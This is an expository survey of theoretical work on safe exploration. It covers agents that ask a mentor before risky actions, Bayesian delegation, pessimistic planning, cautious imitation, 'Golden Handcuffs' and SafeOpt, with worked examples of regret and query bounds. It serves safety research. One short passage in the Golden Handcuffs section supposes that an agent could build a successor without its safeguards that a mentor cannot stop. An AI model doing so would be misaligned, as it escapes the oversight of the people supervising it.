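The mentor's policy in this construction can be arbitrarily complicated, because it can assign either action to each section independently. The possible policies shatter a set with one input from every section, so their VC dimension is *f*. Ordinary online learning is also impossible for such a class. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an agent can be safe when the mentor's policy comes from a simpler class.

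### Using the mentor's answer for a similar input

If the agent is ever to act alone, it has to apply the mentor's past answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do this for similar inputs, and call the assumption local generalization. Let π(*x*) be the mentor's action for input *x*, and let μ(*x*, *y*) be the payoff of action *y* for that input. For some constant *L* and all inputs *x* and *x*′, the assumption is that

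|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L*·‖*x* − *x*′‖.

The left side is the difference it makes at *x* if the agent takes the action the mentor chose for *x*′. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two inputs. If *L* is 1 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the borrowed action adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. In the paper's example, if a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too.

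The vessel that cracks above an unknown temperature shows when the assumption fails. Suppose that each day someone requests a temperature, and the agent can run the vessel at that temperature or refuse, which is always safe. The mentor runs it up to 0.6 and refuses above that. If the risk of cracking rises gradually from zero at 0.6, the assumption holds, since an agent that runs the vessel at 0.601 because the mentor ran it at 0.599 takes only a tiny risk. If the vessel is certain to crack at any temperature above 0.6, the same choice destroys it. The assumption then fails for every value of *L*, because two requests on opposite sides of 0.6 can be arbitrarily close together.

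Whether the assumption holds also depends on how the inputs are encoded as numbers. If the risk of a spot on an X-ray jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good encoding would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent only needs a way to measure how far a new input is from those it has already asked about, and does not need to know this encoding or the value of *L*.

Neither local generalization nor a simple class of policies is enough without the other. The construction with independent sections shows this for local generalization, which it satisfies. Plaut and colleagues prove it for simple classes, using a mentor who takes action 1 in one hidden section and action 0 everywhere else. These policies are intervals, which have VC dimension 2. The payoff is now 1 if the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise, so one mistake is fatal.

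With 100,000 sections and 10,000 queries, the agent has at most a 10% chance of finding the hidden section. Over a million rounds, about ten inputs fall in that section. If the agent has not found it and always takes action 0 where it has not asked, it fails at the first of these inputs. If it instead tries action 1 in a section it has not asked about, that section is almost certainly the wrong one. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 90%, and tends to 100% as *T* grows. This problem would be easy for an ordinary learner, which could make a mistake in the hidden section and remember it.

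### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

When both conditions hold, a fairly simple algorithm works. It combines an ordinary online learner, which tries to predict the mentor's actions, with a test of whether the current input is familiar. In each round:

1. The online learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for a stored input at which the mentor chose that same action. If none lies within a distance ε, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the input together with the answer.
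3. If there is such an input, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. With a small fixed probability, the agent also queries the mentor to train the online learner, however familiar the input is.

The test in step 2 depends on the proposed action. Suppose ε is 0.025, the mentor has said "run" at 0.58 and "refuse" at 0.63, and the new request is at 0.60. If the learner proposes "run", the agent goes ahead, because the mentor gave that answer only 0.02 away. If the learner proposes "refuse", the agent asks, because the nearest matching answer is 0.03 away. The agent can therefore ask about an input that is close to earlier ones, if the mentor's answers to those inputs differ from the proposed action.

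The original version uses Hedge, a standard method that gives every policy a weight and chooses which policy to follow with probability proportional to its weight. After a training query, it lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed with the mentor. Since the policy class may be infinite, the agent runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the class.

The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the damage each mistake can do. Suppose there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, a million rounds and inputs between 0 and 1. As explained earlier, a learner that sees every label makes at most ten mistakes on this class. With the settings from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the agent makes a training query in each round with probability 3.16%, which gives about 31,600 queries in total. The learner makes at most ten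 mistakes in the rounds with queries. Those rounds are a random sample of all rounds, so the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at most 10/0.0316, or about 316.

With ε = 0.001 and *L* = 1, a mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action for an input no more than 0.001 away. Together, the 316 mistakes add at most 32 percentage points to the mentor's risk. This is a weak guarantee, but it improves with longer runs. With 10¹² rounds, ε is one millionth, the agent makes at most 10,000 mistakes, and the added risk is at most one percentage point.

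In the example, the distance test adds at most about 2,300 queries for the two actions. If the learner's proposal matches the mentor's answer, the new input is more than ε away from every stored input with that answer, and at most 1,000 such inputs fit between 0 and 1 for each action. If the proposal is wrong, the new input may be very close to a stored one, but this happens at most once per mistake. A smaller ε would make each mistake less harmful but require more queries.

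With more than two actions, the agent can run one copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take that action. The bounds on mistakes and queries then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### Cut-offs that can be any number

The bound of ten mistakes holds because there are only 1,024 possible cut-offs. If the cut-off can be any real number, the midpoint adversary described earlier can force mistakes forever. Plaut and colleagues deal with this in two ways.

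Their main result for such classes assumes a weaker adversary. It chooses a distribution for each input instead of the input itself, and the distribution can't give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a region that covers 1% of the range can receive at most 10% of the probability, so the adversary can't choose the midpoint exactly. A finite VC dimension is then enough, and cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1.

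They also give an algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that withstands a full adversary. It divides the range into buckets of length 1/*g*, asks the mentor once in each bucket that an input reaches, and reuses the answer throughout that bucket. After using a bucket *T*/*g* times, it splits the bucket in half. The half that contains the earlier query keeps its answer, and the algorithm asks again only if an input arrives in the other half. The adversary can still force mistakes forever by placing inputs on both sides of the cut-off, but the loss from each mistake is at most *L* times the length of the bucket, and the bucket around the cut-off keeps shrinking.

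If the mentor's policy switches actions only a few times along the range, so that it has *K* segments, the total added risk is at most 2*LKT*/*g*². For inputs between 0 and 1, the agent makes at most 5*g* queries. A cut-off has two segments, so with *L* = 1, a million rounds and *g* = 20,000, the agent makes at most 100,000 queries and adds at most one percentage point to the mentor's risk. The agent can be safe here even though an ordinary online learner cannot bound its mistakes, because a mistake very close to the cut-off does almost no harm, whereas the ordinary learner's mistakes all count the same.

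### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might still do nothing useful. An early version of the paper by Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent's regret and number of queries can both grow more slowly than *T* in a Markov decision process where some actions are irreversible and the agent gets a single attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which the three researchers wrote with Liévano-Karim, shows that they can under local generalization, even if the number of states is infinite and the environment never resets.

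The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

| Starting guarantee | What the reduction adds | Resulting guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A learner that sees every label makes at most *R*(*T*) mistakes in *T* rounds | Query at random, *k* times on average | At most (*T*/*k*)·*R*(*k*) mistakes |
| A learner that queries makes at most *M* mistakes | Ask if no matching answer lies within ε | Added risk of at most *L*ε*M* |
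| An agent adds at most *r* to the total risk, whatever the payoffs | Nothing | Regret of at most (*T* + 1)·*r* in a decision process |

The example with 1,024 cut-offs has already used the first two. The last, which leaves the algorithm unchanged, is the surprising one. Avoiding catastrophe in one environment does not guarantee a high reward there, because an agent can avoid crashing a car by never leaving the garage. The reduction requires an agent that keeps the added risk small for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

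Suppose the payoff of an action is the probability that it leads to some chosen set of states. A "catastrophe" then means that the next state lies outside the set. In "Heaven or Hell", the set could contain only Heaven, so failing to reach it would count as a catastrophe. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on the choice of set, and the bound holds for all sets at once. So at every step, the agent's chance of being in any set of states is at most *r* below the mentor's.

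The proof then splits regret into two parts by asking what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states:

- State-based regret is what the mentor earns in their own states, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this is at most *r* per step, or *T*·*r* in total.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent's own actions earn there. It is at most *r* if rewards also satisfy local generalization. Otherwise, it is at most the number of steps in which the agent's action differs from the mentor's.

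For a million rounds, the earlier figures give *r* = 0.316, so the agent may earn up to about 316,000 less than the mentor, out of a possible million. For 10¹² rounds, the shortfall is at most about 1% of the maximum.

Regret is measured against a mentor who starts from the same state as the agent, so it includes the lasting loss from an early error. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1. The agent does not observe rewards and learns only by imitating the mentor, so it can match a mediocre mentor but has no way to find a better policy.

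### How the number of queries grows

For states described by *n* numbers, the final theorem bounds both the regret and the number of queries to the order of *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). It applies if the mentor's policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, or if they have a finite VC dimension and the adversary's choice of states is smooth. The table omits constants and the factors for the policy class, *L* and the spread of the states.

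| Numbers that describe a state (*n*) | Exponent | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Steps until 1% need a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With *n* = 10 numbers per state, the agent asks for help at about half of its steps. With 100, it needs almost constant supervision in any feasible run. The regret bound grows in the same way, so for *n* = 100 it would allow a loss of 93% of the highest possible reward. The query bound also contains the diameter of the visited states to the power *n*, so doubling the diameter when *n* = 10 makes that factor 1,024 times as large.

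The cause is the number of stored answers needed to cover a space. At a spacing of 0.1, a line of length 1 needs about ten, a square about 100 and a ten-dimensional cube about ten billion. Irreversibility is not the cause, because Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which the agent can recover from every error.

A finite number of states makes the problem easier, because the agent can eventually ask about every state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* cites two earlier results of this kind, Maillard et al. (2019) and Kosoy (2019). In both, the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so neither bound is useful for a robot whose camera never records exactly the same image twice.

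### What the guarantee depends on

The four researchers write that their algorithm "is not ready for practical usage", partly because of the growth in queries. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded data so that its queries don't have to cover the whole space. This looks like the most useful of their remedies, since hospitals and car makers already hold many records of what experts did. But such records would help only in the regions they cover, and the rare situations where the agent most needs a mentor are probably the least well recorded.

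The guarantee also requires the agent to measure distances perfectly. In practice, the agent would use a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and building a reliable one is an open problem. If the detector wrongly accepts an unfamiliar input in 1% of the 316 mistakes in the example, the agent makes about three mistakes for which the theorem sets no limit on the damage. The researchers propose to study more realistic detectors and a less strict form of local generalization.

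The agent can run without knowing the constant *L*, but the added risk is proportional to *L*. Anyone deciding whether the agent is safe enough would therefore need at least a rough upper bound on *L*. The agent's experience does not supply one, because the agent never observes the risks.

The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, which is the realizability assumption again, now applied to a person's behaviour. Without it, standard online learners have regret of about √*T*, which is too large for the final theorem. The model also assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in a given state, and that the agent observes the state completely. A doctor who bases a decision partly on a conversation the machine did not hear would break the second assumption.

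The algorithm also needs a lot of computation. For a smooth adversary, the agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. This approximation may contain up to (41*T*)^*d* policies, where *T* is the number of steps and *d* is the VC dimension of the class. With a million steps, that is 41 million policies for *d* = 1 and about 10⁷⁶ for *d* = 10. The researchers suggest adapting methods from related problems that avoid listing the policies.

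The agent is only about as safe as its mentor. A mentor who causes a catastrophe in one decision out of a million has a 37% chance of making a million decisions without one, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which is realistic for a surgeon watching an operation but less so for a driver with a second to react.

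### Publication and related work

Plaut and colleagues presented their results on avoiding catastrophe at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The extension to decision processes first appeared in February 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026 as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Both papers are purely theoretical.

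Other researchers replace local generalization with assumptions about what the agent believes. The Alignment Forum post *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* considers a learner that faces an adversarial stream of examples and must choose when it is safe to explore. If the learner's beliefs about the risks contain "some grain of truth", both its regret and its number of exploration steps can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Bayesian agents with advisors rely on a similar condition, that their prior includes the true environment.

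*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder problem with the same kind of feedback. The agent classifies text by either calling a costly expert or guessing, and it learns nothing from a guess. The inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and the aim is low regret rather than a chance of disaster that shrinks to zero.

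The mentor is the hardest part of the model to supply at scale, and the four researchers suggest future work on cautious learning without one. They suggest that an agent could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person may become more careful with food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their model cannot use such experiences, because the agent learns only from what the mentor does.

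## Bayesian agents that hand decisions to an advisor

Plaut and colleagues' agent measures how far a new input lies from the inputs it has already asked about. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment or its advisor (another name for a mentor) and gives each one a prior weight, its probability before any data arrive. After each observation, the agent multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The agent lets the advisor act when hypotheses with enough posterior weight disagree about what is safe.

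The idea comes from the version space, where a learner drops a hypothesis after a single mismatch. But when an advisor behaves partly at random, few observations rule out a hypothesis completely. Suppose that the advisor runs a vessel at a given temperature 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 50% of the time under another. If the two start with equal weight and the advisor runs the vessel ten times in a row, the second hypothesis still has a weight of 0.3%. The weight never reaches zero, so the agent's designers have to decide when a hypothesis is too unlikely to matter. Dropping hypotheses too readily may exclude the true one, but keeping them longer makes the agent ask more often.

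### Delegating whatever the advisor might never do

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent in a Markov decision process with traps and no resets. Each of its *N* hypotheses describes both how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. All start with equal weight. The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of *T* steps, it draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. This is posterior sampling.
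2. At each step, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action in this state, the agent delegates and the advisor acts. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
3. It updates the weights and discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If step 3 removes the hypothesis the agent is following, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes any action that passes the test, and delegates if no action passes.

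Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the vessel. Under the first, it cracks at 0.7 and the advisor always runs it at 0.5. Under the second, 0.7 is safe and earns more, and the advisor chooses it 10% of the time. Whenever the agent draws the second hypothesis, its policy recommends 0.7, but the agent delegates because the advisor would never choose 0.7 if the first hypothesis were true. If the advisor picks 0.7, that refutes the first hypothesis. Each time the advisor picks 0.5, the second hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the first. With η = 1%, the agent discards the second hypothesis after 44 such delegations and settles for 0.5. If 0.7 is actually safe, this happens with a probability of about 1%.

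The example uses both of Kosoy's assumptions about the advisor. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so no action it might take is a trap. In every state, it also takes a best action with a probability above some ε, which the agent needs in order to learn that the best action is safe.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the environment, starting from the same state, so a fall into a trap counts in full. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, which gives the agent an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. As a share of the highest possible reward, regret is at most a constant times

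[*N*⁶ · ln *N* · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions and τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable error costs. Regret therefore shrinks as the horizon grows, while the typical number of delegations grows only like the fourth root of the horizon. A horizon 10,000 times as long brings about ten times as many delegations.

The regret bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, *N*. With 10 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 10% and τ = 1, and ignoring the constant, the bound drops below 100% only for horizons of more than 55 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed 110 trillion steps. Part of this growth comes from turning an average over the hypotheses into a worst-case guarantee, which adds a factor of *N*. Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of the number of states and actions to future work.

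The agent can take an action without having seen the advisor take it in exactly the same state. In comments under the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy explains that the agent generalises through its hypotheses, and that regret would otherwise grow with the number of states. According to *New paper*, a 2019 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the same approach can keep an agent from tampering with its reward or advice channel, under certain assumptions. A further variant can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

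### Can an advisor who errs at random be safe to copy?

Kosoy's earlier Alignment Forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows a less perfect advisor, a "soft maximiser" who takes better actions with higher probability but may take any action. A commenter, Tom, objected that such an advisor must have some positive probability of entering a trap. An agent that relies on the advisor can then enter a trap too, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

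Kosoy replied that this argument holds *p* fixed while the horizon *t* grows. In the theorem, the policies of both advisor and agent depend on *t*, and *p* goes to zero. The theorem requires the advisor's rationality, a number β, to grow faster than *t*^(2/3). Roughly, the advisor is e^(−β*x*) times as likely to take an action that loses a share *x* of the total value as to take the best action.

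The reply includes an example with three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap with no reward, action 1 earns 0 for one step, and action 2 earns 1. Suppose *t* is a million and β is 50,000. The trap loses nearly all the reward, so the advisor chooses it with probability about e^(−50,000). Action 1 loses only a millionth of the total, so the advisor is just 5% more likely to choose action 2 than action 1, and alone would earn about half the possible reward. The agent delegates on the order of *t*^(2/3) times, here 10,000, and from then on takes the action the advisor chose most often, which is the better action with probability about 99%.

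This answers the objection mathematically, but it requires the advisor to become more careful as the horizon grows. A person who keeps making one mistake per million decisions has a 1% chance of hitting a trap in 10,000 delegations. A horizon of 10¹² steps involves about 100 million delegations, which makes a trap practically certain, so Tom's conclusion is right for such an advisor.

The 2019 paper avoids the question by assuming that the advisor never takes a trap action. Its test depends heavily on this assumption, because an advisor with even a tiny chance of taking every action would make every action pass. In the comments under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy refers to a generalisation that allows a small probability of lasting harm from the advisor.

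The advisor also needs to know the environment in some sense, since otherwise neither the advisor nor the agent could solve a problem like "Heaven or Hell". For an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a weaker guarantee that the agent does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

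Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite Markov decision process. The environment may depend on the entire history and only has to belong to a countable set of world-models. The agent selects models in descending order of posterior weight until they cover more than a share β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

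| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of a new plan | Value of a familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 8% | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the new plan, which is worth 0.81 on average, compared with 0.53 for the familiar one. With β = 95%, the pessimistic agent considers A, B and C. The new plan's worst case is then 0, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. With β = 85%, it considers only A and B, so it chooses the new plan.

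A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so it needs a mentor to show it better strategies. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world. It asks if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive number. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8 in the drawn world, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with 15% probability.

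In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on the total number of queries or on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. They knew of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for instance a particular kind of accident. The list of world-models contains one that behaves identically to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan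 or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

This works even if nobody can describe E in advance, as long as a program could recognise it within the computing limits that define the list. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Bad luck can lower the true world's weight, and the twin's along with it, but the chance that the true world's weight ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%.

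### Imitating only where the plausible policies agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, remove rewards. Their agent tries to imitate a human demonstrator, and its hypotheses are policies the demonstrator might be following. It keeps every policy whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

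Suppose one top policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another with 60% and 40%. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 60% and 30%, and queries the remaining 10% of the time. If each policy instead put all its probability on a different action, the agent would always query. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the agent never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes, because that action's minimum probability is zero.

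One experiment tested the agent on an invented travel agency, where a demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible policies. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent made 487 queries on average and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the agent queried the demonstrator at about 4% of those steps. The agent was still cautious after 1,000 steps, when it gave one combination of features a probability of 11%, compared with the demonstrator's 22%.

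The theory is far weaker than this result. If θ is the query probability at each step and *w* the prior weight of the true policy, the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is at most

|A| · (24/*w* + 12)/α³.

For the travel agency, with equal prior weights and the experiment's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Because it limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities, the total number of queries may still be infinite, but the expected number in *T* steps grows no faster than *T*^(2/3).

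The true policy stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, so a smaller α strengthens this guarantee, but it also loosens the bound on queries. With ten equally likely policies, two actions and an α of 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 99%, but the bound on queries falls below the number of steps only after about 500 billion steps. Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether the dependence on α can be improved. They suggest starting with a period when the demonstrator takes every action, which would usually greatly raise the true policy's weight.

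They also prove that events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the agent, if neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the agent or the demonstrator chose an action. But in the example with ten policies and 1,000 steps, the theorem is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−800,000). In practice, it protects against events that the demonstrator would never cause, but gives little assurance about rare accidents.

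### Golden handcuffs

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* maximises expected reward, and it is cautious because of the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds where rewards can be −*L*, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might lead to a reward of −*L*.

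Two conditions give control to a mentor:

- If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor acts for one step, and the agent then checks again.
- At step *t*, with probability *t*^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and follows it for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

The first condition provides safety. If the agent assigns probability *p* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)·*p*, which reaches −1 when *p* is 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of the worst outcome is enough to lower this bound to −1. A mentor has to know a safe action but does not have to recognise every catastrophe.

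The second condition lets the agent discover strategies that only a mentor knows. The stretches have to be long because a good strategy may take time to produce rewards. With γ = 0.9, the chance of starting a stretch at the millionth step is 1%, and a stretch that starts then lasts about 23 steps. These stretches take up at most about 35% of the first million steps and 0.7% of the first 10¹².

The expected number of handovers for safety is at most *L*/(1 − γ)·ln(1/*w*), however long the run, where *w* is now the prior weight of the true environment. If an environment takes a program of *b* bits to describe, the prior gives it a weight of 2^(−*b*). For 100 bits, γ = 0.9 and *L* = 1,000, this bound is about 690,000 handovers.

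The performance guarantee compares the agent at each step with the best mentor that has a reasonable chance of being selected. The gap at a step is how much better that mentor would do from the current position. Over *T* steps, the sum of the squared gaps grows no faster than *T*^(2/3)·ln *T*, so the number of steps with a gap above any fixed size is sublinear. Cohen and Hutter proved no such rate for their agent. However, the constant in the bound contains *L*², and in the example with a single mentor the bound is vacuous until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps.

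Like the guarantee for R-max, both agents' performance guarantees apply from the agent's current situation onward, so they leave out any loss from having fallen into a trap earlier. Kosoy's regret would include that loss, but for these agents only the safety theorem protects against it.

That theorem guarantees that the optimising policy never triggers a simple event E before a mentor has done so. "Simple" means that a short program can decide whether E has just occurred. If the shortest such program has *K* bits, the guarantee holds whenever *L* is at least 2^(*K*+*C*), where the constant *C* does not depend on E.

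The proof uses the same kind of twin as before. The prior includes programs that imitate the true world until E happens and then give a reward of −*L* forever. Their share of the total weight is at least about 2^(−*K*), and no observation made before E can reduce it. If *L* is large enough, this share lowers the expected value after E to −1 or below. The agent would have to hand over control there, and the optimising policy never takes an action that leads to such a point. Unlike the guarantee for the 2020 agent, this one has no failure probability and does not depend on how complicated the true environment is.

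A larger *L* also requires more precedents. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must cause the event's first 36 occurrences before the optimising policy can cause one. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the required *L*. For *K* + *C* = 100 bits, *L* must be about 10³⁰, and the limit on safety handovers rises to nearly 10³³.

The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If *L* is large, merely reaching a step whose number has a short description, such as one million, can be enough to trigger a handover. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* also warns that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

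### Prior weight, computation and doing better than the mentor

| Agent | When it hands over control | Bound on queries |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | A remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action | With high probability, on the order of the fourth root of the horizon |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The mentor looks better than the agent's worst case, or that worst case is zero | None, but the probability goes to zero |
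| Imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Top policies give different probabilities | Finite sum of cubed probabilities |
| Golden Handcuffs | Expected value is −1 or less, or at random | Finite for safety, plus on the order of *T*^(2/3)·ln *T* for exploration |

The first three agents are safe only if the truth has some prior weight. If every hypothesis on Kosoy's list is wrong, they may all falsely imply that the advisor might take a fatal action, in which case the agent takes it without asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but have not proved it. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs holds whatever the true environment is, because its proof uses only the prior, but the agent's performance guarantee still requires the true environment to have prior weight.

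A richer list is more likely to contain the truth but is harder to compute with. Golden Handcuffs uses a prior over all computable environments, and no computer can calculate the resulting policy. Cohen and Hutter limit the list to programs that run within set time and memory, so their agent is protected only against events that such programs can detect. The result is still intractable unless the list is very simple. Kosoy's algorithm is easy to run, but only with a short list of finite models. The travel agency is the only experiment in these four papers. Its policies split into 12 independent features, so the agent could update each one separately.

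How far an agent can surpass its helper depends on what the helper demonstrates. The imitator has no rewards to learn from, so it can't improve on its helper. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy with an advisor who is right 10% of the time, but only because, in each state, the advisor sometimes shows the best action.

Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever β is, their agent eventually chooses "heads" more than half of the time, so it earns more than the mentor's average of 0.75. This improvement requires only actions that the mentor has already taken many times. A Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough *L* will not cause a simple event that no mentor has ever caused, even if a better result requires it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* suggests using more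 capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

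## Safe exploration when nobody can be asked

In "Heaven or Hell", an agent without a mentor can only guess. To explore safely, it needs another source of information about danger. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown environment.

Several things can replace a mentor's answers. The designers may know exactly what behaviour is dangerous, which solves the problem but is seldom realistic. The agent may have a safe action or policy to fall back on. It may also be able to measure how close it is to danger before any harm occurs. Most methods start from something the agent knows to be safe and assume that danger changes gradually from one situation to the next.

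### Growing outwards from a safe starting point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems such as choosing electrode settings for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each option *x* has an unknown value *f*(*x*), which the agent can measure only with noise. The agent looks for an option with a high value but must never try one whose value is below a threshold *h*. It starts with at least one option it knows is safe and a Lipschitz constant *L*, an upper limit on how fast *f* can change with distance. If *f*(*x*) − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) is at least *h*, where *d* is the distance between the two options, then *x*′ must also be safe.

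Suppose an agent sets the speed of a machine between 0 and 1. The machine resonates around 0.7 and shakes itself apart there. Its safety value is |*x* − 0.7| − 0.1 and the threshold is 0, so speeds between 0.6 and 0.8 are unsafe and all others are safe. The agent does not know this formula. It knows only that 0.2 is safe and that *L* = 2 is a valid limit. Without noise, it proceeds as follows:

1. At 0.2 it measures a value of 0.4. The value can fall by at most 2 per unit of speed, so it stays above the threshold for at least 0.2 in either direction. This certifies every speed from 0 to 0.4.
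2. At 0.4 it measures 0.2, which certifies speeds up to 0.5.
3. At 0.5 it measures 0.1, which certifies speeds up to 0.55.

Each measurement halves the remaining distance to 0.6. The agent can get arbitrarily close to 0.6 but never passes it, so it never discovers that speeds above 0.8 are safe too. A measurement certifies every speed within some distance of the one measured, so a measurement below 0.6 that certified 0.8 would also certify 0.7, which a valid *L* rules out. If the machine produces most at full speed, the agent never achieves that output, however long it runs. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best option that a safe learner can reach from its starting point.

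The choice of *L* affects both safety and speed:

| Assumed *L* | Speeds certified by the measurement at 0.2 | Measurements needed to certify 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too low) | All, including the unsafe ones | 1 |
| 1 (exact) | Up to 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | Up to 0.4 | 6 |
| 10 | Up to 0.24 | 36 |

*L* is usually unknown. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that *L* is critical for safety, and that worst-case values are typically so large that they prevent the safe set from growing. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants of SafeOpt don't use *L* and rely on statistical confidence bounds alone, so their safety depends on how well the statistical model describes *f*.

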